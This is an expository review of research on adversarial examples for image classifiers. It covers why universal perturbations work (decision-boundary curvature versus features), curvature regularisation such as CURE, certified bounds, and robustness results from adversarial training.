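In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe the research as still at an early stage and sort the proposed explanations into two groups. According to the geometric explanations, the boundary near different images has the same orientation or bends in the same directions. According to the feature-based explanations, v contains a pattern that the network recognises regardless of the underlying image.

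### Shared normal vectors

The first geometric explanation, from 2016, is that the normal vectors to the decision boundary near different images point in similar directions. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the minimal perturbations r(x) of many images as normal vectors. They scaled each one to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix N.

The singular values of N show how widely the normals are spread across different directions. If 100 normals are identical, N has one singular value of 10 and the rest are zero. If they are at right angles to each other, all 100 singular values equal 1. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Most of the normals therefore lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input.

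A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole input space. A few hundred images already reveal many of the shared directions, which helps explain why they are enough to compute a fairly good universal perturbation.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If random noise needs a length of 20,000 to cross the boundary, the boundary is about 50 away. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace has a typical component of 200 along any one normal in that subspace. If every normal lay in the subspace and every boundary were flat, the vector would cross the boundary for about 40% of images. It could never cross for more than half, because it would move the other half away from their nearest boundary.

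The 2016 algorithm reached 85%, and its developers attributed the difference to its search for a good direction instead of picking one at random. A year later, they concluded that shared normals were only part of the explanation.

### The theorem for flat boundaries

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) first examined how much shared normals can explain. A flat boundary lies on only one side of an image, so they looked for a universal direction, a vector v for which either adding or subtracting v changes an image's label. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes, one such direction can fool every image, but adding the same v to every image can fool only half of them.

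Let every image be at distance 1 from the boundary, and suppose that at least a share s of the length of every r(x) lies in a subspace of m dimensions. If the boundary is flat enough around each image, there is a v with length at most

ρ = √(em) / (δs)

that works for at least 1 − δ of the images, where e ≈ 2.72. The proof has three steps:

1. Draw v at random from the subspace, with length ρ.
2. For any one image, the chance that v or −v reaches the boundary is at least 1 − δ, because a random vector in m dimensions typically has about 1/√m of its length along a given normal.
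3. Averaged over all v, the share of images fooled is therefore at least 1 − δ, so at least one v must do that well.

For a linear classifier with L classes, the normals are differences between the classes' weight vectors, so they span at most L − 1 dimensions. With ten classes, m = 9, and for δ = 0.2 the theorem gives a length of about 25 times the distance to the boundary. A random vector in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space would need a length of about 220 times that distance to do equally well.

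The theorem explains why linear classifiers are vulnerable, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found it insufficient for deep networks. A deep network's normals usually spread over many more dimensions than there are classes, so m is large and the perturbation the theorem guarantees is much longer than those found in practice.

### Why curvature helps the attacker

If a boundary bends towards an image, the image can reach it by moving sideways, at right angles to the shortest route out. Suppose the image's region is a disc of radius 5, and the image is 4 from the centre. The shortest route out has length 1, and moving sideways in either direction reaches the edge after 3 units, since 3² + 4² = 5². If the boundary were flat, sideways movement would never reach it, and if it bent away from the image, the gap would grow.

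A universal perturbation therefore doesn't need to point along anyone's normal. It only needs a direction in which the boundary bends towards most images.

The second theorem makes this precise. Again let every image be at distance 1 from the boundary, and take a subspace S with m dimensions. For a random direction v in S, consider the plane that contains v and the minimal perturbation r(x). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume that, for almost every image, the boundary in this plane bends towards the image with a strength of at least κ, except for a share β of the directions. Some vector of length at most

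ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) · κ⁻¹ + κ⁻¹ᐟ²

then fools at least 1 − δ − β of the images. Leaving out the factor that depends on δ, the length is about κ⁻¹/√m + κ⁻¹ᐟ².

The κ⁻¹ᐟ² term is roughly the length of the sideways route. The other term accounts for the chance that a random v also points slightly away from the nearest boundary. This outward component shrinks as m grows, so extra dimensions help, provided the boundary bends in them too. If the boundary is flat, extra dimensions hurt, because v has to point along the normal and they make v's component in that direction smaller.

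The next table applies the formula with m = 100 and δ = 0.2. In each plane, the inequality in the proof keeps the image's region inside a disc of radius 1/(2κ), half the radius of 1/κ given in the paper's illustration. All lengths are multiples of the distance to the boundary.

| Radius of the disc | κ | Guaranteed length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 31 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 246 |

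For comparison, the flat theorem gives 82 when all the normals lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, so curvature gives a better guarantee only if it is strong. The curvature must also persist, because the image's region has to stay inside the disc out to the full length ρ. Measuring curvature at one boundary point is not enough to show this.

The second theorem assumes nothing about whether the normals are similar, so it does not generalise the first. The two theorems describe different ways one vector can fool a network on many images.

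### The test on CIFAR-10

To find shared curved directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the matrices of second derivatives at the points on a LeNet's decision boundary nearest to 100 CIFAR-10 training images. The leading eigenvectors of the average span a subspace S_c. Jetley and colleagues later adopted the same method.

Near new images, the average curvature over random directions in S_c was clearly positive when the subspace was small. This supports the theorem's assumption but doesn't fully confirm it, because an average is weak evidence about the directions with the least curvature or about what happens farther from the boundary point.

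The fooling rate tests more directly whether the theorem describes the network. If it does, random vectors from S_c should be universal perturbations. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images, at one fifth the length of the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The 2016 algorithm reached a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 images instead of 100.

Random vectors from a subspace built out of normal vectors fooled far fewer images than vectors from S_c. S_c also contains a good part of the normals, but that alone doesn't explain why its vectors did better, because the other subspace was designed to capture as much of the normals as possible. On this network, at least, curvature adds something that shared normals don't provide.

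The universal perturbations from 2016 also point in directions along which the decision boundary is curved, even though the algorithm that made them never measures curvature. For LeNet and CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted the boundary in slices that contain both a universal perturbation and an image's minimal perturbation. The boundary bent strongly towards the image in these slices, whereas it was nearly flat in slices along random directions.

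### Diversity, transfer and failed retraining

A shared curved subspace would account for three earlier findings. One is that a network has many different universal perturbations. If almost any vector in S_c works, any number of them can be drawn at random, and they will be nearly orthogonal to each other. Two random vectors in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. The vectors drawn from LeNet's subspace had cosines below 0.1, as did the five perturbations that the 2016 algorithm found for GoogLeNet.

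Universal perturbations would transfer between networks if the networks had similar subspaces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the subspaces of LeNet and NIN by finding the pair of directions, one from each, with the smallest angle between them, then the next such pair, and so on. The first few angles were very small, unlike those between two random subspaces. They also took a direction from CaffeNet's subspace and drew slices of VGG-16's decision boundary along it. In most of their examples, the boundary also bent towards the image.

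The subspace might also explain why retraining VGG-F on ten universal perturbations helped so little, since other directions in the subspace may still have fooled the retrained network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred this from the variety of perturbations and did not measure the curvature of a retrained network. The survey's simpler explanation, that the ten perturbations stayed fixed during training, would fit the result equally well.

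The 85% result is for LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10. For the larger ImageNet networks, the evidence consists of example slices. Even so, Moosavi Dezfooli named curvature as the key property behind universal perturbations in his 2019 thesis.

### Universal perturbations as features

A different explanation starts from the network's output for the perturbation alone. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and their sum separately, and recorded all 1,000 class scores each time. They measured how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

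The first test of the method used 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. The correlations correctly identified that photograph in 96% of those cases.

For a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the scores for the sum of image and perturbation followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost uncorrelated with those for the image alone. The image hardly affected the result, although a person looking at the sum would see almost only the image. This result is the basis for the survey's view of images as noise added to the perturbation's own features. The effect was weaker for a universal perturbation with no target class.

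Perturbations made for a single image gave the opposite result. The network's scores for the perturbed image still resembled those for the original, and the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise. Such a perturbation produces misleading features only when added to its own image, which may be why it rarely works on others.

If images act only as background noise, it shouldn't matter which ones an attacker uses to compute a universal perturbation. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations from ImageNet and from three unrelated photograph collections, with eight target classes. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations moved an average of 58.9% to 60.0% of images to the target class, depending on the collection. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the images must have some of the structure of real photographs to work as well.

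### How much like a class is the pattern?

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used a ResNet-18 to make universal perturbations aimed at ten broad ImageNet classes, then cut random patches out of them. The patches that worked best on their own were also the ones a person could most easily recognise, for instance as part of a bird.

Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted by more than eight pixels, while a perturbation made for one image became no better than chance. This fits the feature-based explanation, because a network that has learned to recognise a bird's head should recognise it in more than one place.

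Yet universal perturbations carry little information about the real classes. Park and colleagues took training images, added a perturbation aimed at a random class, and relabelled each image as that class, so that only the perturbation linked the image to its label. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unperturbed ones, where guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The networks reached 74.5% when each training image had its own perturbation, but only 23.2% when the perturbations were universal.

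They also varied the number of images each perturbation had to work on. The new network's accuracy fell as that number rose.

| Images per perturbation | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

A universal perturbation therefore looks more like its target class to a person, but a new network learns less about that class from it. The perturbation seems to rely on a few patterns that one network reacts to very strongly.

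Transfer results also support this. Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation to make VGG-19 classify images as "sea lion". It worked on 75.6% of images on VGG-19 and 44.5% on the closely related VGG-16. On GoogLeNet it still changed 39.8% of labels, but only 0.02% of images were classified as sea lions, so GoogLeNet was not responding to sea lion features.

### The directions a network classifies with

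The geometric and feature-based explanations may describe the same thing. Jetley and colleagues argue that a strongly curved direction is a feature, and that the curvature measures how sensitive a class is to it. They found that the score of a class c changed in nearly the same way on every image when they moved along one of these directions. Approximately,

f_c(x) ≈ G(a) + H(rest of x)

where a is the component of the image along the direction. Because G does not depend on the rest of the image, the same step adds about the same amount to the score everywhere. If a step raises "frog" by 3 points, every picture in which "frog" trails by less than 3 becomes a frog, provided the other scores stay put. A single direction then acts as a universal perturbation for that class.

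If these directions are features, the network should need them to classify ordinary images. Jetley and colleagues tested this by keeping only an image's components along chosen directions. In many cases, the network reached most of its usual accuracy with a fairly small number of the most curved directions per class. The flattest directions contributed very little.

They found the same pattern in the singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations. Computing these vectors requires no second derivatives, which let them extend the test to ImageNet networks. When they restricted DeepFool to chosen subspaces, it found small perturbations only in those that the network used for classification.

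This makes it less promising to train networks to suppress the shared curved directions, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed. Jetley and colleagues argue that suppressing directions the network relies on must reduce accuracy, and that the remaining directions would still be vulnerable. As an example, they removed fine detail from ImageNet pictures by shrinking them from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. DeepFool perturbations computed for the original AlexNet fooled AlexNet with the resizing step on only 42% of images. Making the perturbations ten times longer raised this to 88%, and they were still under 2% as long as the image. The argument concerns networks as ordinarily trained, and might not apply to one that learned different features.

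### Telling the explanations apart

The comparison on LeNet is good evidence that flat boundaries do not fully explain universal perturbations. The explanations based on curvature and on features are much harder to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues accept that the findings of Jetley and colleagues fit their own, but hold that the perturbation's features can explain its effect without reference to the shape of the boundary.

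The two explanations differ in one prediction, the effect of −v. If v works because the boundary bends towards the image, −v should push images into the same class. If v works because it looks like a sea lion to the network, there is no obvious reason why the negative of that pattern would also make the network classify images as sea lions. Jetley and colleagues found that adding or subtracting their most curved directions pushed images into the same class, as the geometric explanation predicts, but they had chosen those directions for their curvature. Subtracting one of the "sea lion" perturbations, which an optimiser found without using curvature, would be a fairer test.

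The most recent evidence supports the feature-based explanation. Sun and colleagues measured the entropy of each layer, which is low when a few units account for most of the activity. In a ResNet-50, early layers had similar entropy with and without a universal perturbation. In the deepest layers, entropy was clearly lower for perturbed images and close to its value for the perturbation alone. Six other networks gave similar results. All the perturbations came from the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed to maximise the features of a target class, so the result may not hold for the universal perturbations of 2016.

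To test the supposed cause, they also altered images to lower the entropy in a chosen layer, without computing any universal perturbations, and trained each network to label these images correctly. The share of images that a universal perturbation moved to its target class fell from an average of 79% to 3%, and accuracy on unaltered images dropped by about two percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't rule out curvature as the cause, because training on perturbed images can also change the shape of the boundary.

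All seven networks are convolutional and were designed between 2014 and 2018. The curvature experiments used even older networks. Universal perturbations also fool much newer systems, including CLIP encoders and the language models built on them, but neither the curvature test nor the entropy test included such models.

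## Adversarial training and the curvature of the loss

Adversarial training is the most reliable known way to make a network resist small perturbations, and it also makes the loss much less curved around each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, argued that this flattening causes the robustness. They tested this by training networks directly for low curvature, without training them to classify perturbed images. This gave most, but not all, of the robustness of adversarial training.

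Loss curvature, ν, is distinct from boundary curvature and describes how fast the slope of the loss changes as the image changes. It is the largest eigenvalue of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 in the most curved direction and ν = 4. Moving the image by 0.5 in that direction raises the loss by 0.5 due to the slope and another ½ · 4 · 0.5² = 0.5 due to the curvature.

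### Fine-tuning on DeepFool images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it for 20 more epochs on images perturbed by DeepFool. Their 2015 fine-tuning experiment had measured distance and accuracy. This time they also examined the shape of the decision boundary by plotting two-dimensional slices of the input space, each containing an image, the normal vector to the boundary and one random direction. After fine-tuning, the boundary was flatter and farther from the image. The same happened with a network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

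They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of H at 100 test images by comparing gradients at nearby inputs. Before fine-tuning, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones.

The next table gives the network's accuracy under four attacks, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 38.0% | 61.0% |
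| DeepFool, ℓ∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The choice of attack made a difference of almost 38 percentage points before fine-tuning and about four afterwards. A single gradient step is the best possible attack only if the loss is linear, so the gap after fine-tuning is small, as we would expect if the loss were nearly linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out the odd consequence that the network became harder to fool, but an attacker no longer needed a sophisticated method to fool it.

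### How curvature limits the distance to the boundary

To explain why lower curvature might help, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived bounds on the length of the minimal perturbation r* for a classifier with two classes. Such a classifier changes its label when the loss reaches a threshold t. For the usual logarithmic loss, t = log 2 ≈ 0.69, the point where both classes have a probability of one half. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the amount by which the loss has to rise, and let g be the gradient at x. Close to x, the loss is approximately quadratic:

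ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

The minimal perturbation is then the shortest r for which gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr is at least c.

The lower bound comes from asking how much a perturbation of length α could possibly achieve. The first term is at most ‖g‖α, when r points along the gradient. The second is at most ½να², when r points along the most curved direction. No perturbation can succeed unless ‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c, and solving this for α gives

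‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · [√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1]

For the upper bound, they pick one particular perturbation and work out when it succeeds. Let u be the most curved direction, with length 1. Moving along u, in whichever direction the loss slopes upwards, changes the label once |gᵀu|α + ½να² = c. The minimal perturbation cannot be longer than this one, so

‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · [√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1]

The table applies both formulas to the case ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and gᵀu = 0.5. The formulas divide by zero at ν = 0, but they approach c/‖g‖ and c/|gᵀu| as ν goes to 0.

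| Loss curvature ν | Lower bound on ‖r*‖ | Upper bound on ‖r*‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

If the loss were exactly linear, the distance would be c/‖g‖ = 1. With the same gradient and starting loss, a curvature of 4 reduces it to between 0.50 and 0.59.

The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's component along u averaged 43% of the gradient's length before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards, compared with about 2% for two random directions. The bounds are therefore close together for the fine-tuned network.

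The bounds have two weaknesses as an explanation of the fine-tuning result. They describe the effect of ν when g and c stay fixed, but fine-tuning can change all three. They also assume that the quadratic approximation still holds at the boundary, which may be too far from the input for the approximation to be accurate.

### CURE

Lower curvature might be only a by-product of adversarial training. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed CURE (curvature regularisation), which adds a penalty for curvature to the training loss. Ideally the penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. That average needs many samples, so CURE uses one well-chosen direction instead:

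1. Compute the gradient ∇ℓ(x) at the image.
2. Take the sign of each entry and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction z.
3. Move the image a distance h along z and compute the gradient again.
4. Add γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² to the loss, where γ sets the weight of the penalty, and update the network's weights.

If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients are identical and the penalty is zero. The direction matters because only a few eigenvalues are large. Suppose one eigenvalue of H is 4 and the other 3,071 are zero. For a random z of length 1, ‖Hz‖² averages 16/3,072, or about 0.005. For a z with 43% of its length along the curved direction, as the gradient had, ‖Hz‖² is about 3. Using the gradient itself instead of its signs gave almost the same results.

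They fine-tuned ordinary networks in this way for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where h = 1.5 would move each value by only 0.03 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would move each value by about 7/255. The 0-to-1 scale seems likelier, because 7/255 is close to the attack limit of 8/255 and the aim was to flatten the loss over more than a tiny neighbourhood.

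The next table compares CURE with adversarial training. The attack is projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and with 10 steps and a limit of 12/255 on SVHN.

| Network and training | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
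| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, CURE | 91.1% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, adversarial | 93% | 33% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE in their abstract as "on par with adversarial training", which is too generous. CURE is behind by 7.4 percentage points on the first network, 4.4 on the second and 4.6 on the third. Later in the paper, they describe the results as slightly worse and suggest that adversarial training may have effects that a second-order analysis misses, or that they chose γ and h badly. The adversarial training figures also come from earlier publications, so the networks' training differed in more than the defence.

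The gap remains under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 38.50% for CURE and 44.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The leaderboard describes the CURE network as a ResNet-18, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images matches that of the WideResNet in the CURE paper.

CURE's robustness is real, however. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from loss values at random nearby points. SPSA would usually be stronger than projected gradient descent if the gradients were masked, but it was weaker, leaving the WideResNet with 44.5% accuracy. CURE also needs less computation, because its penalty takes two gradients per image while a strong attack takes about ten.

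CURE provides good but incomplete evidence that lower curvature makes a network more robust. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on curvature alone achieved between 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and curvature fell as robust accuracy rose during fine-tuning. But the penalty compares two gradients, and a network can also reduce it by making both gradients smaller. Smaller gradients also increase the distance in the bounds, so CURE doesn't completely separate the effect of curvature from that of slope.

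### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, which lets tiny changes to many pixel values add up. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later concluded that networks become more robust when the loss is more linear near the data, which seems to contradict the earlier explanation.

The bounds show how both can be right. For a linear loss, the distance to the boundary is c/‖g‖, which is very small if the gradient is large, so linearity alone does not protect a network, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued. Curvature shortens this distance further because it lets the loss rise faster than the gradient at the image would suggest. A robust network needs both a small gradient and low curvature.

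The accuracies before fine-tuning show roughly how much each effect matters. Without an attack, the ordinary ResNet-18 labels about 95% of images correctly. One gradient step, which uses only the linear approximation, reduced this to 38%, and twenty steps, which can follow the curvature, reduced it to 0.2%. At this limit, the linear explanation is enough for more than half of the images, and most of the others need an attack that adapts as the gradient changes.

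These results do conflict with a different version of the linearity hypothesis, in which linearity is the whole problem. Under that version, making a network more nonlinear should make it more robust, but CURE improved robustness by making the loss more linear.

### Penalising departures from linearity

CURE compares the gradient at only two points. Local linearity regularisation, which a team including Fawzi introduced in 2019, searches the whole region an attacker can reach for the point where the linear approximation is worst:

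max |ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(x) − rᵀ∇ℓ(x)| over all ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose the loss at an image is 0.1 and a linear estimate from the gradient gives a loss of 0.5 at a nearby point, but the actual loss there is 1.5. The error is 1.0, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A second penalty keeps the gradient small, which seems necessary given the discussion above. Searching for such a point takes a few gradient steps per image, but fewer than adversarial training typically needs.

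RobustBench lists a network trained this way at 52.84% robust accuracy, well above both CURE and the network of Mądry and colleagues. The three networks have different architectures, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result shows that a method based on linearity could compete with the adversarial training of its time.

### Activation functions with low curvature

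Another way to limit curvature is to change the network's activation function σ, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reused the 2018 bounds to motivate this. For a network with two layers, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the matrix of second derivatives is

W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

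so it is small if the second derivative σ″ is small and the weights don't grow to compensate. In adversarially trained ResNet-18s, activation functions with a larger maximum σ″ did give larger eigenvalues.

The main benefit was a reduction in robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images while it gradually falls on test images. The table compares ReLU with SiLU, a similar but smooth function. The last column gives the result for the best version of the network saved during training.

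| Data and activation | Robust accuracy, training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU | 79.9% | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SiLU | 37.8% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

On CIFAR-10, SiLU shrank the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 percentage points to 7 by lowering training accuracy, without improving test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SiLU's accuracy was 5.5 points higher than ReLU's at the end of training, but stopping the ReLU network's training early gave the same gain. Low-curvature activations therefore make adversarial training more stable without making the best network more robust.

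Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) found in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* that the curvature of an activation can also be too low. They used a family of activation functions with an adjustable maximum σ″ and varied that maximum from 1 to 50. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose, peaked when the maximum was between 4 and 10, and then fell. The pattern was the same for ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, three versions of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained one network per setting, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

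SiLU is in the same family, with a maximum σ″ of only 0.5, far below the best range. This may be why it limited how well the network fit the training images in the earlier experiment. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline above 10 to the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. They did not report ν, the curvature with respect to the image, so their result doesn't contradict the 2018 bounds. But it does show that minimising the curvature of every component doesn't produce the most robust network.

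### From an approximation to a guarantee

The 2018 lower bound relies on an approximation, but it becomes a guarantee if someone can prove a limit on the curvature everywhere. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, did this using class scores instead of the loss. Let m be the lead of the correct class over a rival, g the gradient of that lead, and K a proven limit on how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance. No perturbation shorter than

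(‖g‖/K) · [√(1 + 2Km/‖g‖²) − 1]

can let the rival overtake. This is the 2018 formula with K in place of ν and m in place of c. The certified radius is the smallest value over all rival classes.

The simpler certificate described earlier gave a radius of 0.6 for a lead of 0.3 that could shrink by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. If the gradient at the image has a length of only 0.2, the curvature certificate can use this gentler slope.

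| Proven limit K | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.46 |

In this example, the curvature certificate is better only if K is below 1. Entesari and colleagues give the general condition. In some cases, they also use K to prove that a perturbation of a certain length must succeed.

They compute K one layer at a time. If a layer g feeds into a layer f, the limit for the two together under the ℓ2 norm is

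K_total = K_g · L_f + K_f · L_g²

where L_f and L_g are the layers' greatest slopes. With K = 0.5 and slopes of 1 in both layers, the total is 1. With slopes of 2, it is 3. The limit can therefore grow quickly with depth unless training keeps the slopes small, and Entesari and colleagues suggest adding it to the training loss for this purpose. Their method requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and they tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

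### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Researchers also use "flatness" for how little the loss changes when the network's weights change instead of the image. Many had hoped that networks with flat losses in this sense would be robust too. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) proved a limited version of this in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

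They measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, in the layer that turns a network's features into class scores. For a single image, it equals

‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)

where w contains the layer's weights, φ(x) is the list of features it receives, and ŷⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. If the features change smoothly with the image, low sharpness limits how much a small perturbation can raise the loss. But the guaranteed radius stops growing as sharpness approaches zero, because higher-order terms in the loss remain. Flatness therefore guarantees robustness only within a limited neighbourhood.

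The sum in the formula depends only on the network's confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when each has a probability of 50%, and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. A network can therefore have a flat loss because it is confident, even if its answer is wrong.

Walter and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying the final weights of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by factors of up to 50. With larger factors, the loss stayed flat for longer along an attacker's path, then rose sharply. The loss looked much flatter around most images, but the distance to the decision boundary was the same for every factor because such scaling doesn't move the boundary.

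They also tracked sharpness during an ordinary projected gradient descent attack. It peaked near the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, then fell almost to zero as the attack moved into a region where the network was confidently wrong. They call this region the "uncanny valley".

These experiments concern the weights, but the same problem affects ν. Where a ReLU network's scores are linear, the loss curves with respect to the image only because scores are converted to probabilities, and this curvature also disappears as confidence grows. A low ν at an image therefore doesn't prove that the boundary is far away. The evidence for CURE depends on attacks that searched for the boundary, not on the curvature measurements alone.

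### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training would need far less computation if it could perturb each image with a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues found that training on such a weak attack gives little protection against stronger ones. Later researchers got one-step training to work by starting from a random point near each image, but it could still fail suddenly. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is much more abrupt than the robust overfitting described above. Within about one epoch, accuracy under projected gradient descent drops almost to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even rises.

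Curvature explains how a network can resist a one-step attack but fail against projected gradient descent. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1, rises to 2 halfway along the one-step perturbation, and falls back to 0.1 at the end. The one-step attack tests only the end point, where the loss is already low, so training changes little. Projected gradient descent finds the halfway point and fools the network. A loss that rises and falls over such a short distance must be strongly curved, and researchers see the curvature jump when robustness collapses.

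The jump alone doesn't explain why the network starts to curve the loss. In 2022, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that the training images can trigger it. They added a faint pattern to each image, using a different one for each class. The patterns made the images easier to classify, but an attacker could erase them within the allowed limit, so they were non-robust features. One-step training collapsed at much smaller values of ε on these images than on the originals.

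They argue that the planted pattern offers a shortcut. The network learns to combine it with the robust features in the images, which requires a more nonlinear function. The extra curvature makes the one-step attack less effective, and once that attack no longer finds the perturbations that fool the network, training stops protecting against them. Because the researchers changed only the images, this is direct evidence that features in the data can cause the collapse, though it doesn't prove that similar features cause every collapse on ordinary images.

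A penalty on curvature can prevent the problem. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced one that keeps the gradient at an image pointing in nearly the same direction as the gradient at a random point nearby. It closely resembles CURE but compares only the directions of the gradients, so shrinking the gradients doesn't reduce the penalty. On RobustBench, the resulting network has a robust accuracy of 43.93%, about the same as the larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained with many steps per image.

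### The best robust accuracies and what they cost

The most robust networks today come from adversarial training with far more data and computation, rather than from curvature penalties. On CIFAR-10, the leading network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the 50,000 real ones. A smaller network trained with 50 million synthetic images reaches 70.69%, so six times as much synthetic data and a larger network added only three percentage points.

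Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to remove. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), research on CIFAR-10 suggests that robust accuracy would level off near 90% no matter how large the network and dataset became. This is partly because some perturbed images also fool people, so their original labels are no longer clearly right.

The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet appears to be 71.0% under AutoAttack, reported by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. The previous best was 59.6%. The network labels 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. The attack can change each pixel by at most 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the records on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

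The ImageNet network has about one billion parameters. During training it processed more than five billion image samples, drawn mostly from a collection of 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. This took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record. Wang and colleagues used small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then switched to larger images and three-step attacks for a short final stage. They estimate that training without these two shortcuts would have taken about 250 times as much computation.

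In a smaller test of the second shortcut, a network trained mostly on one-step attacks ended up as robust (52.5%) as one trained only on three-step attacks. One-step training can therefore work well at this scale if training on a stronger attack follows it.

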